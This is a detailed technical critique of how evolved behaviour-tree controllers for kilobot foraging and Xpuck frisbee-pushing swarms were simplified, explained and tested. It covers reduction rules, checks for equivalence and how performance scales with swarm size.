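Jones and colleagues refer to the three branches under the root as clauses, and explain them by imagining a single kilobot with no neighbours in range. The first clause drives the robot forward as long as it is outside the food region. When the robot enters the food region, the second clause makes it turn left and move forward repeatedly until it is out again. The first clause then drives it forward, probably into the nest.

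According to the paper, the third clause runs if the robot leaves the food during the second clause and then re-enters it, or if it moves towards the food with neighbours around. This produces some extra left turning. The paper adds that the nest test in this clause always fails, because a kilobot cannot move 59 mm in half a second.

The simulated paths are consistent with the overall interpretation. Robots running the first-generation tree make wide loops through the food, while those running the final tree stay mostly in the nest and the gap.

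The checks from here on apply the published definitions to the tree by hand. They are not in the paper or the thesis, and no simulation has confirmed them.

The first clause helps explain the low score. The tree does not check whether the robot is carrying food or has reached the nest, so a robot that enters the nest delivers its item and keeps driving until it meets food on the far side. The paper's diagram marks the nest as 200 mm, which must be the radius, because the starting grid would not fit inside a nest 200 mm across. A straight trip from food to food through the centre is therefore 600 mm long and takes 75 seconds. At that rate, a robot could deliver about four items in five minutes, compared with 12 by the shortest route.

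The first clause also limits the influence of neighbours. Jones and colleagues suggest that neighbours improve foraging because their messages let the second clause move a robot away from food generally, instead of responding only at the edge of the food region. However, the first clause always succeeds outside the food region, so the selector does not reach the second clause there. Only a robot in the food region, or one finishing a series of moves that began there, can respond to messages about distance.

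### The missing food test

The reduced tree has six fewer nodes than the original. The removed nodes are the four merged sequences, the comparison on line 15, and the food test on line 10. Nothing in the published explanation justifies removing the food test.

Line 10 is identical to line 8, and only one forward action separates them, so it is easy to mistake for a duplicate. But that action takes a tick. Suppose the second clause begins at tick 0:

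| Tick | Nodes that run in the second clause |
|---|---|
| 0 | line 7 starts a left turn |
| 1 | line 7 finishes, line 8 tests the food change, line 9 starts a forward move |
| 2 | line 9 finishes, line 10 tests the food change, line 14 starts a left turn |
| 3 | line 14 finishes, line 15 succeeds, line 16 starts a forward move |

The robot updates its registers between ticks 1 and 2, so line 8 can succeed and line 10 can then fail. This can happen, for example, when a robot on the edge of the food detects food at tick 0, loses it at tick 1 and detects it again at tick 2.

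If line 10 fails, the original tree exits the second clause and starts the left turn on line 21. The reduced tree also turns left at tick 2, because its next action is the turn from line 14. The two trees differ at tick 3, when the reduced tree starts a forward move and the original doesn't. The reduced tree is therefore not equivalent to the original, although one such difference changes the robot's position by only about 4 mm.

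The formal simplification rules in Jones's thesis allow most of the changes. One regroups nested sequences, and another removes a test from the start of a sequence if the test is certain to succeed and changes nothing. Line 15 meets these conditions once the nodes are regrouped, but line 10 does not, because success at one tick does not guarantee success at the next.

The thesis reprints the same reduced tree without line 10. Neither account mentions running the reduced tree to see whether it behaved like the original, a test that might have exposed the error.

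### A branch ruled out by physics

Jones and colleagues argue that the nest test on line 23 always fails because the robot is too slow. This differs from the argument about line 15, which succeeds whatever number is in the register, because line 23 could succeed if the number were low enough.

The threshold is −0.05853, and the thesis confirms that the distance registers are in metres, so the test succeeds only if the nest distance falls by more than 58.5 mm in one update. A kilobot moves about 4 mm in that time, so movement alone cannot make the test succeed.

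However, the robot does not measure its movement. It calculates the distance from messages, and that distance can jump. If no messages arrive, the software sets the distance to 0 for a robot inside the region in question and to 500 mm for a robot outside it. It then averages the last five values to smooth out noise. The register holds the change in this average, which works out as

Δ(*t*) = [*d*(*t*) − *d*(*t* − 5)] / 5

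where *d*(*t*) is the unsmoothed distance at update *t*. Each update adds one new value to the average and drops the value from five updates earlier, so only those two affect the change.

Suppose a robot in the food region has received no messages for several seconds, so its nest distance is 500 mm. A neighbour then comes into range and provides a route to the nest of length *x*. The register now holds (*x* − 500)/5, and the test succeeds if this is below −58.5 mm, so *x* must be less than about 207 mm. For example, a route of 150 mm gives a change of −70 mm.

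Routes this short should be common. Each hop can cover about 100 mm, so any route with two hops is short enough. The robot needs to miss messages for only one update. That puts one value of 500 mm into the average, and the register falls by the same 70 mm when the value drops out five updates later. The simulator lost 5% of messages at random, so a robot with only one neighbour in range would miss an update about every ten seconds.

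The final left turn runs only if the third clause reaches its nest test during one of these falls. The definitions allow this but don't determine how often it happens. Each time, the branch adds one turn of about 16°, so the effect is small. A simulation that recorded every time line 24 ran would show how much it matters.

The result also depends on how the distance definition is read. In the paper, the distance defaults to zero "if in a food or nest region". The sensible interpretation is that each distance is zero only in its own region. Taken literally, though, the rule would also set the nest distance to zero in the food region, so the nest test could succeed when a robot entered the food region, even with no neighbours.

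The other detail is the repeat node on line 22, which in the kilobot study runs all five tests within one tick, so they read the same number and four of them are redundant. An earlier chapter of the thesis defines a repeat node that runs its child once per tick. Under that definition, the fall would have to last for five updates in a row. Regaining contact can produce such a fall because of the averaging, but only if the first test coincides with the first update after contact returns.

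An analyst who rules out a branch on physical grounds therefore has to know both what the robot can do and how the software calculates each register. If the default distance were 290 mm instead of 500 mm, regaining contact could never lower the register enough, even with the same tree and robot. Jones and colleagues kept the nest test and the turn after it in their reduced tree, so their mistake affected the explanation but not the simplification.

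### Entering the food

The same averaging affects a robot's first arrival at the food. When an isolated robot drives in from the gap, its unsmoothed food distance drops from 500 mm to 0 in one update, but the average falls by 100 mm per update and takes five updates to reach 0. For about two and a half seconds, the register reads as if the robot were still approaching the food.

Suppose the tree tests for food at the first update inside the region:

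| Tick | Food change | What happens | New command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 mm | first clause fails, second clause starts | left |
| 1 | −100 mm | food test fails, third clause starts | left |
| 2 | −100 mm | nest test fails, so the whole tree fails | none |
| 3 | −100 mm | first clause fails, second clause starts | left |
| 4 | −100 mm | food test fails, third clause starts | left |
| 5 | 0 | nest test fails, so the whole tree fails | none |
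| 6 | 0 | first clause fails, second clause starts | left |
| 7 | 0 | food test succeeds | forward |

The tree commands five left turns before the first forward move, for a total of about 79°. It gives no new command at ticks 2 and 5, and the published definitions do not specify what the motors do then. If the robot keeps turning, the total is about 110°. A later robot in Jones's thesis stops whenever its tree gives no new movement command, but neither account shows that the kilobots did so.

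The robot turns less if it enters the food just after the tree has tested for it. The first clause then takes one more tick to finish, and the tree commands only three left turns, totalling between 47° and 63°, before the robot moves forward.

Without the averaging, the register would show the whole drop of 500 mm at once and return to zero before the first food test. The robot would turn left by about 16° and then move forward. Most of the initial turn therefore comes from the averaging filter, whose length Jones and colleagues chose in simulation as a compromise between responsiveness and stability. Shortening the filter to make the robot more responsive would also make it turn less sharply at the food.

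In the trace, the third clause does more than the published account describes. Jones and colleagues say it runs when a robot re-enters the food or approaches it with neighbours nearby. By their definitions, it also runs when an isolated robot first enters the food, and it produces up to two of the left turns that begin to turn the robot around.

After that, each full pass through the second clause commands two left turns and four forward moves. The robot turns about 32° and travels 16 mm, so it follows a tight left curve with a radius of about 3 cm. If it leaves the food partway through a pass, it normally finishes the pass before the first clause takes over, because the selector has memory.

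### From one robot to the swarm

It is convenient to start reading the tree as if the robot were isolated, but the robots begin 50 mm apart and can receive messages from about 100 mm away. They also get in each other's way, and a robot's distance registers can jump when a neighbour moves out of range. A robot's behaviour in the food therefore depends on where the other robots are, even though the winning tree has no node for crowding or signalling.

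Jones and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an evolved tree is not enough to predict the swarm's emergent behaviour, though they expect it to help. In a 2019 study of another swarm, Jones, Hauert and colleagues simplified and analysed an evolved tree, then used the analysis to improve the tree.

The winner was also only one of several solutions. Jones and colleagues removed redundant nodes from the best trees of the five most successful searches, then listed which registers and node types each tree used. The fourth-best tree used almost all of them, while the other four used about half. Together, the five trees used every register and node type.

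The team found no obvious link between the features a tree used and its score, and suggested that there may be several ways to solve the foraging task. The winner scored far above the median of the 25 searches, after an improvement that appeared around generation 30. If the search had explored the possibilities well, the team would have expected other runs to find similar improvements.

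## The frisbee-pushing swarm: choosing a controller and reducing it from 134 nodes to 9

Jones's team lost a working food test when they simplified the kilobot tree by hand. For their 2019 study, they wrote a program to do most of the simplifying and a check that compares the shorter tree with the original. They reduced the tree they chose to explain from 134 nodes to nine.

The swarm was nine Xpucks. An Xpuck is an e-puck, a two-wheeled research robot 75 mm across, with an added computer powerful enough to simulate the whole swarm. The evolutionary search ran on these computers while the robots drove around. A desktop PC started the experiment, recorded it, and relayed trees and some sensor data to the robots.

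### Sixteen minutes of evolution

The swarm had to push a blue plastic frisbee towards one end of an arena 2 m long and 1.5 m wide. Whenever the frisbee touched either end wall, the experimenters paused the robots and put it back near the centre.

The software reduced each camera image to three yes-or-no values for whether there was blue on the left, in the centre or on the right. Eight infrared sensors detected walls and other robots, but the frisbee was too low for them to detect. A motion-tracking system used Wi-Fi to supply a compass heading and the positions of other robots within half a metre.

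The score was the average speed of the frisbee towards the target end, as a fraction of a robot's top speed:

*F* = −ΣΔ*x* / (*tv*)

Here Δ*x* is each movement of the frisbee along the arena, *t* is the length of the run and *v* is the top speed of 0.13 m/s. The minus sign is there because the target end lies in the negative direction. A negative score means the frisbee moved the wrong way overall.

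During evolution, the program also subtracted 1 from a tree's score if the frisbee never moved, and scaled the score down if the tree filled more than half of its memory. Filling half the memory takes roughly 1,000 nodes, based on the node sizes in Jones's thesis, so a tree of 134 nodes lost no points for its redundant parts.

Each robot kept its own population of 256 trees and ran every tree in one simulation per generation. Most trees passed to the next generation unchanged, so the good ones built up an average score over several simulations. After each generation, the robot broadcast its best tree and replaced its eight worst with good trees from other robots. Every two minutes, it loaded its current best tree as its controller. A run lasted 16 minutes, and evolved trees controlled the real robots for the last 14, in seven two-minute segments.

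Jones and colleagues report 20 runs. The robots' best trees finished with a mean score of 0.21 in simulation. The real swarm's mean score rose from 0.004 in the first segment to 0.085 in the last. A score of 0.085 is enough to move the frisbee about 1.3 m in two minutes. Scores in the last segment ranged from −0.197 to 0.240, and in four runs the frisbee was moving the wrong way overall.

Jones later retested the trees from each last segment in simulation, so the gap between 0.21 and 0.085 can be split into two parts.

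| Trees and setting | Mean over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Best trees at the end of evolution, with their scores from the search | 0.21 |
| Trees from the last real segment, retested in simulation | 0.14 |
| The same trees on the real robots | 0.085 |

More than half of the fall happened in simulation. The search had two more minutes to improve its trees after the robots loaded theirs. It also picked the highest of many noisy scores, as in the kilobot study.

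Jones attributes most of the remaining difference to chance, because the real score differed significantly from the simulated ones in only two of the 20 runs. But each comparison used only one real score, so it could detect only a very large difference. Across all 20 runs in his table, the real swarms scored an average of 0.053 lower than their simulated counterparts. By a paired t-test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. Some of the loss is therefore probably real, but it need not come from bad physics in the simulator, because each real segment also began with the robots wherever the previous trees had left them.

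According to the thesis, the team discarded nine of its 29 runs because of flat batteries, slow Wi-Fi or both. Discarding them was reasonable, since two of the robots' senses depended on the Wi-Fi, but it raised the average. The nine averaged 0.044 in their last segment, and all 29 averaged 0.072.

### Choosing a tree to explain

Most runs ended with seven or more different trees in control of the nine robots, far too many to explain one by one. The team had also noticed from videos that the swarms moved the frisbee in visibly different ways, which the score did not capture. They took the 33 segments, out of 140, in which the real swarm scored above 0.1, and calculated five measures of behaviour from the recorded data:

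- energy, the total use of the motors
- pushing, the share of robots close enough to push the frisbee
- loitering, the share of robots near the frisbee but not close enough to push
- cooperation, the extent to which the robots close to the frisbee faced the same way
- acceleration, a measure of how jerky the movement was

They then sorted the segments with a self-organising map, which tends to place items with similar measurements in the same or neighbouring cells of a grid. The grid had 12 cells.

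The three best final segments on the real robots came from runs 6, 7 and 11. Jones and colleagues chose run 11, which had the highest simulated score of all 20 runs (0.299) and the fewest different trees. In its last segment, six robots ran a tree labelled 806768, two ran 906737 and one ran 807914. Tree 806768 originated on another robot and spread to those six.

The map seems to have had little influence on this choice. Run 11 stood out for its score and for the dominance of one tree, neither of which was among the five measures. The run also didn't fit a single style on the map. Its four high-scoring segments fell in four different cells, according to the cell listing in Jones's thesis, which numbers the runs differently. One of them shared a cell with the last segment of run 6, which the team had expected to represent a different kind of solution.

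Run 11 was a sensible place to look for a tree worth explaining, but it is weak evidence about evolved trees in general. It was the most successful of 20 searches in simulation, and it was unusually easy to analyse because most of the robots ran the same tree. In a more typical run, an analyst would have to read up to nine trees and work out how robots running different ones affect each other.

The selection also excluded failures. In run 19, the swarm pushed the frisbee the wrong way almost as fast as the swarm in run 11 pushed it the right way. Nobody explained the trees that produced this behaviour, although an engineer concerned with safety would probably want to read them first.

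In Robohub's *robots can now learn to swarm on the go*, Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the paper, says the system is transparent and humans can understand its decision making. The paper supports this by explaining one tree in full. The thesis adds tree 906737 and the trees from the end of run 6, so all the evidence comes from two of the three best runs.

### The rewrite rules

The reduction program classifies each subtree by whether it can change the blackboard and whether it is certain to succeed or certain to fail. An action that sets a register changes the blackboard and counts as certain to succeed. A camera test changes nothing and can succeed or fail. Jones lists eight rules that use this information.

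| Rule | Pattern in the tree | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A decorator forces success or failure on a subtree that only reads the blackboard | Replace both with a leaf that returns that result |
| 2 | A decorator forces a result that its subtree always returns anyway | Remove the decorator |
| 3 | A child of a sequence is certain to fail | Delete everything to its right |
| 4 | A child of a selector is certain to succeed | Delete everything to its right |
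| 5 | A child of a sequence only reads and is certain to succeed | Delete it, unless it is the last child |
| 6 | A child of a selector only reads and is certain to fail | Delete it, unless it is the last child |
| 7 | A sequence or selector has one child | Replace it with the child |
| 8 | A sequence sits directly inside a sequence, or a selector inside a selector | Merge the two |

The program starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. It repeats this until nothing changes, because one deletion can make another possible.

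Here is an invented Xpuck tree with 13 nodes, in which every action succeeds at once.

```
 1  selector
 2  ├─ sequence
 3  │   ├─ always succeed
 4  │   │   └─ condition: blue ahead
 5  │   ├─ condition: blue on the left
 6  │   └─ action: turn left
 7  ├─ sequence
 8  │   ├─ fail
 9  │   └─ action: turn right
10  ├─ selector
11  │   ├─ action: drive forward
12  │   └─ action: stop
13  └─ action: turn right
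```

| Lines | Rules | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1, 5 | The decorator and its test become a "succeed" leaf, which the sequence can do without |
| 7–9 | 3, 7, 6 | Line 9 can never run, so the sequence shrinks to "fail", which the root selector can do without |
| 10–12 | 4, 7 | Line 12 can never run, so the selector shrinks to "drive forward" |
| 13 | 4 | Driving forward always succeeds, so line 13 can never run |

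Five nodes remain:

```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: blue on the left
│   └─ action: turn left
└─ action: drive forward
```

The robot turns left if it detects blue on its left, and otherwise drives forward. A real Xpuck, though, would only drive forward. While writing up his work, Jones discovered that he had set the wrong angle in the test for blue on the left. He had meant it to cover a sector 162° wide, centred on the robot's left side, but had entered 81°. The sector therefore began about 50° from straight ahead, and the camera could see only 28° to either side, so this test and the matching one for the right always failed.

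The reduction program classified both tests as able to succeed or fail, so it would keep the left turn. Its rules depend on accurate information about each leaf. A person who trusted this leaf's name would make the same mistake.

### From 134 nodes to 20, and from 20 to 9

Jones and colleagues describe their automatic method and then report a reduction from 134 nodes to nine, or 93%. Jones's thesis shows that the program reduced the tree only to 20 nodes, and that Jones then cut it to nine by reasoning about what each node does.

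The printed version of the 20-node tree has only 19 lines, probably because the robots' software allows at most four children per node, so the version that runs needs an extra sequence. In the version below, "goal" is the register that sets the robot's direction and speed, and it has two parts, *x* and *y*.

```
 1  selector
 2  ├─ subtree: avoid collisions
 3  ├─ invert
 4  │   └─ selector
 5  │       ├─ sequence
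 6  │       │   ├─ action: set scratchpad
 7  │       │   ├─ condition: blue ahead
 8  │       │   ├─ action: set scratchpad
 9  │       │   ├─ condition: blue ahead
10  │       │   ├─ action: set goal y
11  │       │   └─ sequence with memory
12  │       │       ├─ action: set goal x
13  │       │       ├─ condition: blue ahead
14  │       │       └─ fail
15  │       └─ action: set goal from scratchpad and camera
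16  └─ sequence with memory
17      ├─ repeat 57 times
18      │   └─ action: set scratchpad
19      └─ action: set scratchpad
```

Lines 16 to 19 only set the scratchpad. At the next tick, line 6 sets it again before line 15 can read it, so all four lines are redundant. Once they are removed, nothing follows the decorator on line 3, so it no longer matters whether the decorator inverts the result below it.

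The next deletions are possible because the goal register accepts only one write per tick. Any later attempt returns running and changes nothing. When there is blue ahead, lines 10 and 12 set both parts of the goal, so line 15 can't change it. The value from line 8 therefore goes unused. The failure on line 14 is also redundant, because it only passes the tick on to line 15.

The camera registers stay the same throughout a tick, so lines 9 and 13 repeat a test that line 7 has already passed. That leaves the sequence with memory on line 11 with a single child that never returns running, and the child can move into the sequence above. Nine nodes are left:

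```
selector
├─ subtree: avoid collisions
└─ selector
    ├─ sequence
    │   ├─ action: set scratchpad
    │   ├─ condition: blue ahead
    │   ├─ action: set goal y
    │   └─ action: set goal x
    └─ action: set goal from scratchpad and camera
```

The robot thus has one way of moving when the frisbee is straight ahead and another when it is not.

The node count depends partly on presentation. The team wrote the collision subtree by hand and placed it, along with the root selector, above every evolved tree. The subtree contains five nodes but counts as one here. Rule 8 would merge the two selectors and leave eight nodes. The thesis also includes a ten-node version, which sets the scratchpad just before the node that reads it.

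The program removed 114 of the 125 redundant nodes. It could not remove the other 11 because its rules check only whether a node writes to the blackboard, not which register it writes to or whether anything reads the value. Scheper followed values through the DelFly's tree by hand for the same reason. Compilers already delete stored values that nothing will read, so a program could probably do more of this work if it were given the rule about the goal register.

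Other trees shrank by similar proportions. The program reduced tree 906737 from 235 nodes to 36. It also reduced seven trees from run 6, which had between 56 and 112 nodes, to between 13 and 46.

### Comparing the logs

To check a reduction, Jones and colleagues simulated nine robots for 60 seconds with the original tree, then with the reduced tree. They logged the position of every object at every time step, along with all sensor readings and motor commands, and took any difference between the logs as a sign that the trees were not equivalent. Jones reports that the nine-node version of 806768 also behaved identically to the original.

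This is a strict test of whatever happens during the minute, because a single different motor command would change a robot's position, then its sensor readings, and soon the movements of nearby robots. The nine robots tick their trees about 5,400 times in total, and a difference could appear at any tick.

However, comparing logs cannot detect a change to a branch that never runs during the test. Suppose a tree tells a robot to stop when it has nine or more neighbours, and a bug in the reduction program deletes that branch. In a swarm of nine, no robot can have more than eight neighbours, so the logs still match. In a swarm of 16, the original robots might stop in a crowd while the reduced ones kept driving. This matters because the team later simulated tree 806768 in swarms of up to 16. The argument for each deletion from that tree holds at any swarm size, so the conclusion does not depend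 on the logs alone.

The test can also give a false alarm. Some Xpuck nodes succeed with a set probability, and each simulated robot stores a seed for its random numbers. Deleting one of these nodes that has no effect could shift all the later draws, and the logs would then differ even though the two trees were equally likely to produce any given behaviour.

The logs are most useful for catching mistakes about how the software works, as with tree 906737. At the start of each tick, the software fills the goal register with a special value meaning "not a number", and it accepts a write only while that value is still there. One node in 906737 calculates a new goal from the current one before any other node has set it in that tick. The result is also "not a number", so the register still counts as unwritten and a later node can set the goal.

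Under the stated rule of one write per tick, that later node should have no effect, so an analyst could justify deleting the failure leaf that leads to it, just like line 14 above. The logs would show the error because the software itself produces them. Jones kept the leaf in his simplified version.

### Different labels, same behaviour

Jones and colleagues compared the three trees from run 11 in pairs before analysing any of them. They found that 806768 and 807914 differed only in branches that never ran, so seven of the nine robots were running functionally the same controller. Both trees originated on the same robot, and a mutation or crossover in an inactive branch would give a tree a new label without changing its behaviour.

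The paper and the thesis do not specify whether these branches can never run or just did not run in the situations that came up. They can never run if the rules reduce both trees to the same nodes, but if the team only compared logs, we know only that they did not run in those situations.

Run 6 has a similar puzzle. Jones compared its eight final trees and found one identical pair, which left seven distinct trees. He then described six of them using one short structure with four adjustable settings. But his table gives the same four settings for trees 905166 and 1507078. If the short structure described both trees completely, they would be identical, and the comparison should have paired them.

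The program had reduced 905166 to 15 nodes but 1507078 only to 46, so the short description of the larger tree may leave out something that occasionally runs. A misprint in the table or a leftover random test could also explain the mismatch. Running both trees from the same starting positions and finding the first tick at which their motor commands differ would help identify the cause.

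## The frisbee-pushing swarm: explaining and testing the nine nodes

The reduced tree 806768 gives an Xpuck two ways of moving when its hand-written collision avoidance detects no obstacle. Jones and colleagues call them B1, which runs when the frisbee is straight ahead, and B2, which runs the rest of the time. They described both with an equation and used it to work out how a robot should push the frisbee. In simulation, a single robot often failed to push it that way, but two robots together succeeded.

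### The equation

Both behaviours set a goal vector, which gives the direction the robot should move in.

B1: goal *x* = blue *y* − 20.7 × up *x*, and goal *y* = prox *x* + 6.5 × up *y*

B2: goal = (a vector of length 1 at 39°) + 12.3 × blue

All the vectors are from the robot's point of view, with *x* pointing forward and *y* to the left, so 39° means 39° to the left of straight ahead. Three of them come from sensors:

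- "up" comes from the compass. It has length 1 and points towards the wrong end of the arena, the one the frisbee should move away from.
- "blue" comes from the camera. Each third of the image that contains blue adds a vector of length 1, pointing 18.7° left, straight ahead or 18.7° right.
- "prox" comes from the infrared sensors and points towards the nearest wall or robot, never the frisbee.

An engineer would be unlikely to write B1's formula. It adds the sideways part of the camera vector to the goal's forward part, and the forward part of the infrared vector to the goal's sideways part. Neither term has much effect, so B1 depends almost entirely on the compass. The camera term is always zero because B1 runs only when the camera vector points straight ahead. The infrared term is about 2 at most, and it is usually much smaller because collision avoidance takes over when something is close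 in front.

A separate steering rule, which Jones sets out in his thesis, converts the goal into wheel speeds. It shortens any goal longer than 1 to a length of 1. If the goal points forward, the robot drives forward while turning towards it. If the goal points behind, the robot turns on the spot. For a goal of length 1 at an angle φ from straight ahead, the rule works out as:

speed = 0.092 cos φ metres per second

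turning rate = 199 sin φ degrees per second

A robot going straight ahead therefore moves at 71% of the top speed used in the fitness score, so steady pushing can score at most about 0.71. These formulas and the turning rates below come from applying the rule by hand, and they leave out the frisbee's effect on the robot's movement.

### Three headings

Let θ be the robot's heading, so that θ = 0 means it faces the wrong end and θ = π means it faces the target end. The compass vector is then (cos θ, −sin θ), and without its two minor terms B1 becomes

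goal = (−20.7 cos θ, −6.5 sin θ)

| Heading | Goal | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−20.7, 0) | none |
| π | (20.7, 0) | straight ahead at full speed |
| π − 0.1 | (20.6, −0.65) | forward, turning right at about 6° per second |

At a heading of π, the robot drives into the frisbee and pushes it towards the target end. At a heading of 0, the goal is directly behind the robot, with no sideways component, so the robot stays where it is. Jones and colleagues concluded that a robot placed at random on either side would improve the score on average, because it would push only in the rewarded direction.

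They also say that a robot facing roughly the wrong way turns to face the wrong end exactly and stops. Under the steering rule, it would probably twitch instead. When the goal points behind the robot, the rule uses only the sign of the sideways part and turns the robot at the full 199° per second, or about 20° per tick. A robot that is 1° off would swing past the exact heading, then swing back. The compass reading also arrives about 0.2 seconds late, which could widen the swing until B2 takes over and nudges the frisbee the wrong way. The robot still can't drive forward under B1 in this position, so the main conclusion holds.

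The third heading is 0.1 radians, or 5.7°, away from the target direction. The robot turns right, further off course, and turns faster as the error grows. While the error is small, it doubles about every 0.6 seconds, during which the robot travels 6 cm. Under B1 alone, the robot would soon veer away.

### What one robot did in simulation

Jones and colleagues expected B2 to correct the veering. As the robot turns, the frisbee moves off centre in the image, so B2 takes over and steers the robot back towards it until B1 can resume. They reasoned that switching between the two might, on average, keep the frisbee moving towards the target end.

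In simulation, a single robot did not do this reliably. In one run, it started 20 cm from the centre of the frisbee with a heading of π − 0.1. It turned slowly right, switched rapidly between B1 and B2, turned left under B1, and finally pushed the frisbee in a circle under B2 alone. From other starting positions, it pushed the frisbee along an erratic path towards the target. Jones and colleagues explain that the robot does not always turn far enough to bring the frisbee back to the centre of its view.

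The camera's geometry probably contributes to this. The frisbee is 21 cm across, so when the robot touches it head-on, blue fills all three thirds of the image and the three vectors add up to a vector pointing straight ahead. If the simulator measures angles from the robot's centre, the frisbee has to be about 38° to one side before an outer third is empty and B2 takes over. By then, the robot is pushing the frisbee well off-centre, and the frisbee can slip sideways as fast as the robot turns towards it.

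B2 also has no compass term, so nothing in it indicates where the target end is. While the frisbee fills the left and centre of the image, B2 keeps steering about 10° to the left, and the robot can circle indefinitely with a radius of about 14 cm.

The equation gives the robot's movement for any set of sensor readings, but the next readings depend on how the frisbee slides. Jones and colleagues needed a simulation with friction and collisions to predict those readings. The simulation showed that their expectation, though reasonable, was wrong for a single robot.

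### Two robots together

However, when Jones and colleagues put two robots side by side behind the frisbee, 10 cm apart and facing the target end, the frisbee's path wavered but never turned into a circle.

They explain this as mutual correction. If the frisbee drifts to the right, the right-hand robot spends more time in B2, which turns it left towards the frisbee and brings the path back. The left-hand robot does the same when the frisbee drifts left. Collision avoidance also contributes by keeping the robots apart, turning one away when the other comes within about 3 cm. The equation leaves out collision avoidance, so it does not fully describe even one robot in a pair.

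Jones and colleagues identified this pattern from a plot of the robots' paths. The simulator can record which behaviour each robot is running at every tick, so they could have tested the explanation by checking whether a robot's share of time in B2 rises before the frisbee turns back. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports this measurement.

Another simulation in Jones's thesis complicates the explanation. He rotated the starting arrangement by 90° so that both robots faced a side wall, and compared tree 806768 with a simple tree that only drives forward and avoids collisions. Robots running the simple tree pushed the frisbee steadily towards the side wall, whereas those running 806768 turned and pushed it towards the target end.

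The forward-only robots had no B1 or B2 and did not use the camera or the compass, but they still pushed steadily because they stayed aligned with each other. Part of the evolved pair's steadiness may therefore come from pushing the frisbee at two points instead of one. The evolved tree's clearer contribution is steering the frisbee in the right direction.

### One hundred thousand random starts

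Starting two robots behind the frisbee makes their task easier. To find out how much this mattered, Jones and colleagues ran 100,000 two-robot simulations each of tree 806768 and the forward-only tree.

The frisbee started in the centre of the arena. The robots were scattered around it with a standard deviation of 20 cm in each direction, excluding any positions that overlapped. Their headings were centred on the direction away from the target end, with a standard deviation of 1.5 radians (86°), so about 70% of the robots started facing more away from the target end than towards it. Each simulation lasted eight seconds, slightly less than a perfect push to the end wall would take.

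Most runs of the forward-only tree scored close to zero. Tree 806768 had a consistently higher median score, which fell gradually as the robots started further from the frisbee. This decline makes sense because they had to spend more of the eight seconds reaching it.

The test is good evidence that two robots can find the frisbee and push it the right way from a wide range of starting positions. It is weaker evidence for the published explanation, because almost any tree that used the camera and compass sensibly should beat the forward-only tree, which cannot steer towards anything.

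Changing one part of the evolved tree would test the explanation more directly. For example, the team could have kept B2 but replaced B1 with an action that drives straight ahead. According to the explanation, B1 makes the robots push only towards the target end, so without it they should still find the frisbee but push it the wrong way much more often. Running one robot from the same starting positions would also show how much the second robot helps.

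### From one robot to sixteen

Jones and colleagues then varied the swarm size from one robot to 16, with every robot running tree 806768. They ran 1,000 60-second simulations at each size. Hamann, Aust and Reina recommend measuring performance at different swarm sizes to check that a design works, in *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*.

Adding robots often brings diminishing returns. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) points out that the coordination needed between units working on the same task can slow the growth in performance or even reverse it. In the frisbee task, robots also block each other, and only a few can reach the frisbee at once. Jones and colleagues therefore expected the score to grow more slowly than the number of robots unless the robots were cooperating. They report that the score grew faster than the number of robots, up to seven robots, and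 treat this as evidence of emergent collective behaviour.

A single robot scored 0.039, which means it moved the frisbee about 30 cm towards the target in a minute. Multiplying this score by the number of robots gives the proportional line.

| Robots | Proportional to one robot | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 0.273 | last size reported as better than proportional |
| 9 | 0.351 | 0.27 |
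| 16 | 0.624 | about 0.3 |

Nine robots, the size of the real swarm, scored below the proportional line, averaging 0.030 each compared with 0.039 for a robot on its own. The score levels off at around 0.3, so seven robots probably did no better than nine, which would put the seven almost exactly on the line. The advantage over proportional growth must therefore have been largest in smaller swarms.

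Growth above the line is evidence that the robots help each other. If they worked independently and each had the same chance of getting into a good position to push, the chance that at least one of seven would do so would be less than seven times a single robot's chance, because sometimes several would succeed at once. Having more robots looking for the frisbee therefore can't by itself explain growth above the line.

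However, the growth does not show how the robots help. They might correct each other through B1 and B2, or push more steadily because they touch the frisbee at two points. Collision avoidance might also divert a circling robot, which would help even if neither robot was correcting the other. A simulation could separate these possibilities by pairing a robot running 806768 with one that avoids collisions but never pushes the frisbee. If the score still rose substantially, much of the benefit would come from interrupting the circle.

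The comparison also depends heavily on how well a single robot performs. Tree 906737, the other tree from run 11, does much better than 806768 with one robot. Its score never grows faster than the number of robots, which Jones attributes to how well it does with just one. In a swarm of nine it does worse than 806768, averaging 0.23 against 0.27. During evolution, each tree's score came from simulations of the whole swarm, so a tree gained nothing from being able to push the frisbee with a single robot.

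Jones and colleagues attribute the plateau near 0.3 to the single frisbee and the robots' maximum speed. The speed limit cannot fully explain it, because steady pushing could score up to about 0.71. The robots also lose time finding the frisbee, getting behind it and returning to it whenever it goes back to the centre.

### Changing four constants

The poor performance of a single robot suggested a way to improve the tree. Jones and colleagues adjusted its four constants by hand, aiming to make one robot push more steadily and to raise the swarm's score. According to the thesis, the better performance of 906737 had also suggested that 806768 might be improved.

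| Constant | Original | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| B1: weight on the sideways part of the compass vector | 6.55 | 2 |
| B1: weight on the forward part of the compass vector | −20.7 | −48 |
| B2: fixed direction | 39° | 70.3° |
| B2: weight on the camera vector | 12.3 | 48 |

The swarm's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.30 over 1,000 simulations with different starting conditions. The single-robot score rose from 0.039 to 0.12.

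The rise in the swarm's average score is far too large to be chance. The scores had standard deviations of 0.044 and 0.041, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of only about 0.002. The improvement is still modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random run of the retuned tree would beat a random run of the original about 69% of the time.

According to the equation, the new constants in B1 should make the robot push straighter. The steering rule shortens long goals, so only the ratio between the two weights matters, apart from the minor infrared term. The sideways weight has dropped from 32% to 4% of the forward weight, so the robot turns much more slowly for the same heading error.

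| Angle away from the target direction | Original turning rate | Retuned turning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 6° per second | 0.8° per second |
| 30° | 36° per second | 5° per second |
| 60° | 96° per second | 14° per second |

A small error now takes about 4.8 seconds to double instead of 0.6. The robot can travel 44 cm in that time, almost half the distance the frisbee has to move from the centre of the arena to the end wall.

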